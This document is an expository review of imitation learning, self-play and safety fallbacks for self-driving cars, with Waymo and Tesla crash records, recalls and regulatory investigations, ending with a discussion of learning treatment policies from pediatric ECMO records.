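As the National Academies report describes, engineers of aircraft controls and other systems whose failure can kill people start by identifying hazards, estimating how likely and severe each one is, and adding safeguards. They then write requirements and test the system against them. The results go into a *safety case*, a structured argument in which evidence has to support every claim. The aim is to bring the risk below a level that society accepts.

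The report cites an image classifier as the best available, with 97.0% accuracy on a standard benchmark. It compares this with the error rate of one in a billion commonly required of safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, because a mislabeled photograph is not the same as a dangerous system failure. Still, testing alone cannot show that a system meets this requirement, because doing so with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

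The National Academies committee wants engineers to design systems that remain safe when a learned component makes a mistake, for example by adding other sensors and fault detection. It also recommends dividing the conditions a system is meant to handle into scenarios and measuring the error rate in each, with stricter limits where mistakes would do more harm. For a driving policy, this would mean setting separate targets for merging and for turning across a crosswalk, so that a weakness in either would show up even if the test data included thousands of hours of lane keeping. The committee also says a separate team should collect the test data.

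A cloned policy fits this process badly because its specification is a set of examples. A conventional requirement might set a minimum distance to a cyclist, while the demonstrations record only the distances drivers left. Developers have to write the safety requirements separately. According to the report, which describes the field at the end of 2024, mathematical proofs that a network meets such requirements do not yet scale to large networks. Developers therefore have to rely on tests, and they cannot check before deployment whether the unfamiliar situations in those tests represent the ones the system will later face. The committee concludes that systems in open environments need a way to detect new situations after release, collect data on them and retrain.

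## What do developers of self-driving cars add to imitation?

In 2018, Waymo had about 60 days of continuous expert driving to copy, cut into some 30 million examples. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) reports that cloning this driving still did not produce a policy fit to drive a car, even though the network's task was simplified. A separate perception system supplied a top-down map of the surroundings, and the network only had to output a path, which a controller turned into steering and braking. The cloned policy followed lanes and stopped at stop signs, but on a narrow street with a parked car, it often hit the car or got stuck behind it.

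### Synthetic mistakes and penalties

The researchers altered recorded paths to create examples of maneuvers the drivers never made. They moved the midpoint of a path by up to half a meter in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the new midpoint to the original end. The second half of the curve shows the car returning to its lane. In training, they gave altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the policy would not learn to weave.

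They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The collision penalty is

$$\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,O(x,y)$$

where the map has $W \times H$ pixels, $B(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the car will cover a pixel, and $O(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user covers it and 0 otherwise. On real recordings this penalty soon has almost no effect, because the drivers hit nothing and the policy quickly learns roughly where they went. Some of the altered paths run into other cars or over a curb, so the penalties keep working. Finally, the researchers switched off the imitation objective for a random half of the examples, which left only the penalties and some related objectives to guide the policy there.

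They tried each version on 20 simulated variants of several scenes:

| Training | Passing a parked car | Recovering from a drift |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Collides about half the time | Never |
| Plus altered paths | Collides about half the time | Half the time |
| Plus penalties | Collides about half the time | Half the time |
| Plus imitation switched off for half the examples | Collides 10% of the time | Always |

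The last version was not better everywhere. Behind a slow car, it twice tried to pass and grazed the left edge of the road. Its predictions were also further from the human's path than the plain clone's, although it drove far better. It later drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software. They expected difficult interactions such as merging to require exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

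### Adding a reward

Lu and colleagues took that step at Waymo four years later. Their policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The first term is the reward the policy earns by driving in simulation, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The second is the cloning objective, averaged over $N$ recorded decisions and weighted by $\lambda$. Both terms guide the policy in familiar states, but it has to rely mainly on the reward in states unlike any in the log.

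The reward covers only safety. Let $d$ be the distance in meters to the nearest vehicle and $e$ the distance to the road edge, which is negative if the car has left the road. Then

$$R = \min(d-1,\,0) + \max\big(\min(e-1,\,0),\,-2\big)$$

A car that passes a van with 40 centimeters to spare gets a reward of −0.6 at that step, and one that stays at least a meter from vehicles and road edges gets zero. The car has to learn everything else, including traffic rules, from the cloning term.

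The researchers cut more than 100,000 miles of driving into 10-second segments and ranked them by difficulty. For the ranking, they trained a classifier on human labels to predict whether an existing Waymo planner would have a collision or near miss if it drove the segment in simulation. All methods did best when trained on the hardest 10%. A failure in this table is a collision or a departure from the road:

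| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation, which is the paper's headline result, and 55% less often than plain cloning. Across all scenes, it failed slightly more often than adversarial imitation, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. It also covered less distance, and a slower car has fewer chances to hit something in ten seconds. In a further experiment, a small reward for progress increased the distance without making the car much less safe.

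Other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the policy. The researchers sorted 40 failures of each method by cause. Replayed road users ran into the policy's car in 15 of the combined method's failures, compared with 6 for adversarial imitation. Real drivers might have braked in some of these cases. Training against replayed traffic also doesn't teach a policy how people respond when it cuts in or hesitates.

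### Where should a drifted car aim?

In closed-loop training, unlike in cloning, the car can drift into states for which the log doesn't contain the right action. Asking a human about every such state is too expensive.

Adversarial imitation trains the policy against a second network that learns to distinguish its behavior from the expert's, so it needs no target for individual states. But training is often unstable, and the second network can overfit. Lu and colleagues also suspect that the second network is insensitive to small collisions, since a path that scrapes a parked car looks much like one that just misses it. Such scrapes made up 16 of the 40 failures with adversarial imitation, compared with 8 for the combined method.

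The other option is to aim for the recorded path. This is reasonable if the car is 30 centimeters to the left of where the human was, but it makes no sense if the human turned left at an intersection and the policy went straight, which may have been just as good a choice. A car that reaches a traffic light two seconds later than the human did also should not try to catch up if the light has turned red.

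Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, keep the car close enough to the log for the recorded path to remain a sensible target. Their policy chooses from a fixed set of short movements. During training, the simulator takes the $K$ movements that the policy considers most likely and carries out the one that ends closest to the human's next position:

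$$c_t = \arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top-}K}\ \text{distance}\big(f(s_t, c),\ \hat{s}_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $f(s_t, c)$ is where movement $c$ would take the car, and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is where the human was. The training target is the movement from the whole set that would have ended closest to $\hat{s}_{t+1}$. With $K = 1$, the car takes the policy's most likely movement. If $K$ equals the number of movements in the set, the car follows the log and the method becomes ordinary cloning. The researchers start from a cloned policy because the method works only if the human's choice is among the $K$ most likely movements.

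This method, called CAT-K, improved a simulator of human traffic so much that a 7-million-parameter network beat a 102-million-parameter one from the same family. In planning for a single car, it reduced collisions by 25.7% and off-road driving by 33.9%.

Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, let the car drift freely. Their network proposes several paths for the next six seconds. During training, they select the path closest to the human's, carry out its first two seconds, and have the network predict again from wherever the car has ended up. They then compare the new prediction with the rest of the recording. Choosing the closest path at the start avoids most wrong turns, so the recording still determines the general direction.

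Developers also had to prevent training from adjusting an earlier prediction to make a later one easier. Otherwise, the network may learn to reach easy states instead of recovering from difficult ones. Networks trained without this restriction had the fewest collisions when they replanned at exactly the interval used in training, and had more at other intervals.

On the nuScenes data, with a new prediction every half second, the method lowered the collision rate from 3.95% to 3.08% and the off-road rate from 5.7% to 1.9%. On drone recordings of busy intersections, it cut collisions by 35% and off-road driving by 61%. On a third dataset, the reductions were only 17% and 10%. The method made little difference when the network predicted all six seconds at once, which suggests that it works by limiting compounding error. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a car that has drifted might be unable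 to rejoin the recorded path. But in their tests, abrupt changes in acceleration became rarer, so the corrections seem to have been feasible over six seconds. They also tried to make the surrounding traffic react, but the simulated cars mostly repeated their recorded movements.

### Self-play

Self-play can train a driving policy without any recorded driving. Copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulator, and reinforcement learning updates the policy from their combined experience. As the policy improves, the other cars it encounters also drive better.

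Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple through self-play in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometers, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. It costs less than $8,000, based on their estimate of under $5 per million kilometers. Up to 150 road users share each simulated world. The reward combines reaching a destination with penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration, among other things. Each road user has its own random weights for these terms, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. Road users can't observe each other's weights, so the policy has to cope with these different driving styles without knowing in advance which one it will meet.

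Even here, most experience soon became uneventful, so the researchers discarded up to 80% of it and kept the moments in which an action had turned out better or worse than expected. A team that relies on recorded driving can also discard uneventful hours, but it has to send out cars to record more.

The policy beat the best specialized planners on three benchmarks without training on any recorded driving. On one of them, built from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged five of these to be its fault. They also report that it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents in simulated traffic made up of its own copies, but this is weak evidence of how it would drive among people.

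GIGAFLOW's policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, which *Pictura* (2026) describes as almost impossible to get from on-board sensors. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, use such a policy to train another that drives from camera images. The teacher trained for 25 billion steps. The student then drove for 150 million steps in a simple world of boxes and strips, while the teacher supplied the path it would have taken from each state the student reached. This is DAgger with a program as the expert, so no human has to supply the answers. The researchers then adapted the student's image processing to real photographs, using pairs of real and simulated views of the same scene.

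They tested the student in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets. A version trained by cloning in the box world scored 18.6. The same network trained with DAgger scored 30.1 when the student controlled only one car in training and 33.2 when it controlled all of them. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the student's own states, and the rest came from the reactive traffic.

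With a stronger network, the self-play student scored 38.5 and a clone of human driving scored 35.7. In the most hostile scenes, the clone scored 32.5 and the student 21.6, apparently because the clone drove fast enough to outrun cars that were trying to hit it. The clone also collided at an average of 5.3 meters per second, compared with 2.0 for the student. On another benchmark, a clone trained with extra recovery examples scored 54.7 and the student 50.1. The box world lacks debris, weather and unusual obstacles. Rowe and colleagues expect the most capable systems to combine self-play with human data.

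### Conventions that a reward does not teach

Two cars approaching a crossing avoid a crash if either one waits. If all drivers gave priority to the side road, they would be as safe as if they all gave it to the main road. Self-play can produce either convention, but only one works among human drivers.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy one. No collisions occurred in 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and a car required to yield to it, but the car with priority gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the yield lines changed the outcome only once. The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. At some red lights, it drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because it was penalized only for crossing the line.

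These policies were weaker than GIGAFLOW's. Their networks were a tenth of the size, and they scored about 30 on one set of CARLA routes, while GIGAFLOW's scored 93. The researchers also chose not to penalize crossing a yield line, since drivers need to stop there only if someone is coming. They say they have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded. Demonstrations are useful here because they show people yielding, so no one has to define what yielding is.

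Self-driving policies may need only a small amount of human data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* added 30 minutes of human driving to a simple reward for reaching a goal safely. The policies could then coordinate with recorded human drivers they had not trained on. Comparable imitation methods use about 1,250 hours of data, 2,500 times as much. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards the policy for behavior that is likely under a large model of human driving.

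*TerraZero* objects that the imitation terms in such methods tie a policy to recorded behavior and keep self-play from exploring beyond it. This restriction matters most in emergencies, which are rare in the logs, and less for right of way, which people negotiate in almost every hour of city driving.

### Waymo's system

Waymo now combines several of these additions. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes three systems built on one large model. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data for the Driver to practice on, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo first trains a large version of each system, then trains a smaller one to reproduce its output, because the large versions are too big to run in a car or in millions of simulations.

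Waymo trains the Driver by reinforcement learning in the Simulator and also from its driving on the road. When the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates a better alternative for that moment, trains the Driver on it and tests the result in simulation before release. The company used to rely heavily on human driving data, but it now has far more data from driverless miles, so the Driver can learn from corrected versions of its own behavior as well as from people.

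Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, describes an independent, AI-based layer in the car that checks every path the Waymo Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law. The layer acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

It is unclear how independent the layer is. According to the December account, the model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If that model fails to detect a cyclist, both the path and the check could be wrong. The Critic also shares this foundation, although Waymo presents it as the safeguard against a Driver that evaluates itself. Neither account reports how often the layer rejects a path or how many dangerous paths it misses.

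### The case for end-to-end learning

A pure end-to-end system is a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that such systems had not met the company's safety bar at Waymo's scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo proposes also favor the company with the longest record.

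In Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), Vijay Badrinarayanan, vice president of AI at the London company Wayve, argues that hand-written safety logic is brittle in situations its programmers did not foresee, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious. Wayve licenses driving software to carmakers, and its chief executive, Alex Kendall, expects it to enter new markets quickly because it does not have to map the roads or write code for local quirks. Tesla moved to an end-to-end model a few years ago and uses only cameras, while Wayve's software can work with many kinds of sensors.

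The two sides' methods overlap. Waymo also trains its model end to end, using errors in the final path to correct every part of the network. Wayve's network also produces a map of safe and unsafe areas and identifies safe paths. The two sides still disagree about whether a separate system must be able to overrule the network and whether detailed maps are necessary.

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles show that a system with these safeguards can operate at scale, but not which safeguards are necessary, because Waymo's two accounts do not compare the same Driver with and without the layer. Wayve says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities without preparing for them, which is evidence that the system adapts to new places but does not show how often a person had to intervene.

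Research at Nvidia, one of Wayve's backers, only partly supports end-to-end training. In its scaling study, adding more human driving beyond a certain point did not help the camera-based policy stay on the road longer. CAT-K, also from Nvidia, shows that training on a policy's own drives can reduce such failures. Neither study tests whether a separate check is necessary. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop but would not call either approach safer.

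### What a fallback can guarantee

A rule-based fallback can provide a mathematical guarantee, if its assumptions hold. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, call an action safe if it leaves the car at least one maneuver, such as emergency braking, that avoids a collision whatever the other road users do. In symbols,

$$\min_{\text{own maneuvers}}\ \max_{\text{others' behavior}}\ \max_{t}\ d(s_t) \le 0$$

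where $d(s_t)$ is above zero if the car is in a collision at time $t$. The last layer of their network replaces any action not proven safe with one that is.

Suppose a car follows another at 20 meters per second. It needs half a second to react and can brake at 6 meters per second squared, while the car ahead can brake at no more than 8. The follower stops within about 43 meters and the car ahead needs at least 25, so any gap above 18.3 meters is safe. If worn tires reduce the follower's braking to 4, it needs a gap of 35 meters. If the car ahead hits a stationary truck and stops at once, the follower needs a gap of about 43 meters.

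The guarantee therefore depends on knowing how the car responds and on assumed limits on what other road users will do. The car's sensors must also have detected those road users, and a safe maneuver must exist at the start. If any neighboring car might swerve at any moment, no action in dense traffic is safe, but milder assumptions rule out behavior that causes some real crashes. The proof also covers only a chosen period, unless the maneuver ends in a state that remains safe, such as standing still off the road. A treatment policy could have a similar layer that caps doses, but the cap cannot guarantee a safe outcome without reliable limits on how a patient will respond.

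A car has infinitely many possible actions, so Geiger and Straehle check a sample of them. They then prove that nearby actions are safe too, using limits on how quickly outcomes can change as the action changes. These limits can weaken exponentially the further ahead they check, so each tested action then covers a much smaller range of others.

Adding the layer only after training creates another problem, because its overrides may put the car in states the policy never learned to handle. The car remains safe under the assumptions, but Geiger and Straehle prove that its departure from the expert's behavior can grow with the square of the horizon, as in cloning. Training the policy with the layer in place makes the growth only linear. On recordings of highway traffic, a policy they trained this way imitated drivers almost as well as adversarial methods without a safety layer.

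## What has driving on public roads shown?

Self-driving cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but their record does not show how well imitation learning works. The deployed systems combine imitation learning with other kinds of training and hand-written rules, and Waymo also runs a separate check on every planned path. Any of these could account for a low crash rate or a failure. To attribute a failure to imitation learning, an investigation would have to trace it to one component and establish how the developers built that component. The federal recall reports on Waymo's cars describe faulty behavior in some detail, but not how the company trained the software behind it.

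### Waymo's crash record

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

The comparison depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers set out their method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's own crashes come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The human rate comes from police records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, with several adjustments:

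- The researchers count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts twice, because both cars also contribute miles.
- They use only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo was driving on.
- They give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.
- They add an estimate of the crashes that police never recorded, which for injury crashes is about 32% of the total.

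The last adjustment is the easiest to dispute. Without it, the human rate would be about a third lower, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Chance matters much less. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about 194. Random variation in a count of that size changes the reduction by only two or three percentage points. Even if the benchmark were twice the true human rate, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

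Critics object that Waymo is grading itself, and that the average human driver is a low bar because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) partly addressed the point about old cars by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for recent car models driven by people. The driverless cars had about 90% fewer injury claims. But Waymo employees worked on this study with the insurer Swiss Re, so the objection about self-grading still applies.

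Another objection is that crash rates don't measure every aspect of safety. For example, they don't include a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a good average safety record is not enough if a car drives negligently or shifts risk onto vulnerable people.

### How many miles show a low rate of deaths?

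Injury crashes are common enough to count. Deaths are much rarer. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. Setting this to 5% gives the distance a fleet must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below $r$:

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. Waymo has now driven about that far, but its record is not free of deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The standard comparison counts such crashes whoever is at fault, and each one raises the distance required:

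| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Highest rate compatible with 270 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.1 per 100 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.8 per 100 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.3 per 100 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 2.9 per 100 million |

Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate it, roughly 40 times Waymo's total. A larger difference takes fewer miles to detect. If Waymo's true rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that it is lower. Waymo's cars have already driven about half that distance, so an answer may come soon.

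The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, though. Waymo's miles span many software versions, and an update can introduce a new fault.

### School buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of a new fault, according to the report it submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA opened its investigation after another incident, in which a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped for a bus, and then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off.

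Waymo's cars already had a feature that avoids blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and moved the car on, which the feature had not caused before. The predictor may have learned from recorded driving, but the recall report doesn't describe its training, so the case is not evidence against imitation learning.

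Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars to give priority to staying stopped for a school bus. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In December it said its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update, so in November 2026 it opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the remedy was adequate (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six.

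The update may still have had an effect. The fault was on the road for about two months before the fix, and the period since is much longer, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the rate had dropped. Some incidents may also have had other causes. In one Austin case, a Waymo stopped behind a bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then passed the bus with its stop arms still out, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

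Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation. The November 2025 update was meant to end the behavior but did not.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures followed a similar pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the 2026 incidents before the summer, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes those in the fall, based on recall documents.

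| Date in 2026 | Reported incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until it improved the handling of closures |
| May 18 | 7 cars, in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits, then a recall of 3,871 cars and a software update |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | – |
| November 9 | 3 | A nationwide halt to freeway driving and a second recall |

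In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that had been planned in advance. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

The June update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25, and by October cars were entering closed lanes again.

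On November 9, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The ban covers both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

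The second recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a software fix, so for now the only protection is keeping the cars off freeways.

Several of these incidents came in clusters, with five on April 19 and seven on May 18. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same place, whereas a human driver may well correctly read a row of cones that the previous driver misread. Clustering also makes statistics on rare events less reliable, because the formula for $n$ treats every crash as independent.

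### Hand signals, floods and a child

On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another about intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer and a collision occurred. Unlike the car in Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' example, which cannot read gestures at all, this one apparently could read them but went wrong when it lost sight of them. Waymo had finished updating its cars on November 6, too recently to tell whether the fix will work.

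Waymo issued a recall in May because its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo updated its maps and tightened its weather limits. It was still developing a permanent remedy at the time of the report. As with the freeways, Waymo sensibly made the cars safer by narrowing the conditions they drive in, but this does not show that the software can handle a flood.

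Federal agencies are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports the injury but does not give a cause.

### Investigations of Tesla

Most Teslas with the company's Full Self-Driving software still require a driver to watch the road. NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million of them in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, into 2.88 million cars, over traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025), the second investigation was based on 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle.

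Two newer inquiries concern Tesla's driverless taxis. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that they meet federal standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit is mainly about the vehicle and Tesla's paperwork, not how well the software drives.

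The other began with a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, with three videos as support. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition. Three videos can justify a closer look, but they provide little evidence of how often the cars speed.

Fatal crashes are hard to interpret from public records. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey that killed a man. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further cases. Redactions in both reports limit what the public can learn. Federal rules also require companies to report a crash if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so "engaged" does not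 mean that the software caused the crash, or even that it was still steering.

### Supervising a car that is almost always right

A supervised system depends on two things, how often the software makes a dangerous mistake and how often the driver catches it. Improving the software can make the driver worse at this job, because a person who has seen nothing go wrong for months stops watching closely. These invented figures show the effect:

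| Dangerous mistakes by the software | Share the driver catches | Mistakes that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100 miles | 99.9% | One per 100,000 miles |
| One per 1,000 miles | 99% | One per 100,000 miles |
| One per 10,000 miles | 90% | One per 100,000 miles |
| One per 10,000 miles | 50% | One per 20,000 miles |

Reducing software's mistakes to a hundredth may not make driving safer if the driver relaxes, and can make it more dangerous. At one mistake per 10,000 miles, a typical owner would see about one a year and might have two seconds to react. Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are poor at watching for rare events and lose practice at the task they are supposed to take over.

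When NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given what it allowed them to do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the warnings worked.

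Crash statistics for supervised cars measure the software and the driver together, so even an excellent record cannot show that the software is ready to drive alone.

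## What can a treatment policy learn from records of care?

Hospitals have not used learned treatment policies on anything like the scale of Waymo's hundreds of millions of driverless miles, so most of what researchers know about these policies comes from old charts of patients the policies never treated. What a policy can learn from these charts depends on what they record.

### Predicting the next hour on ECMO

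In the first of their two ECMO studies, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues described each hour of a child's treatment with 48 numbers. From these, a model predicts whether each of four quantities will rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour. Physicians set the thresholds for what counts as a change:

| Quantity | Threshold | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | 25 mmHg | A measurement of the patient |
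| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood | 5 mmHg | A measurement of the patient |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | 5% | A measurement of the patient |
| Oxygen concentration in the ventilator's gas | 10% | A machine setting |

The researchers call all four "knobs", but a clinician can turn only the last one directly.

Four quantities with three possible outcomes each give 81 combinations, so the researchers trained a separate predictor for each quantity. Each predictor first predicts whether its quantity will change and, if so, then predicts the direction. Plain accuracy is misleading because most hours contain no change. If 95% of hours are "same", a model that always predicts "same" is 95% accurate. The researchers also averaged accuracy over the three outcomes, which would give that model 33%.

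The researchers compared an ordinary neural network, a set of 200 small decision trees, and TabPFN, a network already trained on many synthetic tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. Each model used data from 77 children to make predictions for the remaining child, and this was repeated for all 78. TabPFN had the best averaged accuracy for all four quantities, and its predicted probabilities were the closest to the observed frequencies.

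These results show that patterns in the charts carry over to a new child at the same Dallas hospital, but not that a child would do better if clinicians followed the predictions. The researchers suggest testing whether departures from the model are associated with neurological injury.

### Changes that nobody made

An action label can record a change in the patient's body as a clinician's decision. Suppose a child's arterial oxygen pressure is steady at 90 mmHg, but hourly values scatter around it with a standard deviation of 15, and nobody adjusts the machine. Successive values will still differ by more than 25 mmHg about 24% of the time, and each such difference will be labeled an action. The chance of a "decrease" label is 63% after a value of 120, compared with 5% after a value of 90. A model that learns this pattern will score well by predicting that unusual readings return to normal,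 rather than by predicting clinical decisions.

The labels can also miss real decisions. If a clinician raises the ventilator's oxygen from 40% to 55% halfway through an hour, the hourly averages are 40, 47.5 and 55. Neither step exceeds 10 points, so both hours get the label "same".

The researchers also examined when the models and the labels disagreed. For ventilator oxygen, TabPFN's disagreements clustered in hours when the oxygen concentration was above 36% and had changed little recently. A disagreement can mean that the clinician did something unusual, that the label is wrong or that the model is weak. Someone who knows the case would have to check the chart to find out which.

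### Describing, flagging and recommending

A model of clinicians' behavior can serve three purposes, and each requires different evidence:

| Purpose | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Describing how clinicians decide | Correctly recorded actions, accurate predictions for new patients, and rules that clinicians can read and check |
| Flagging departures from usual care | Evidence that flagged decisions are more often mistakes, and that flagging them improves care |
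| Recommending treatment | Evidence that patients do better when clinicians receive the advice |

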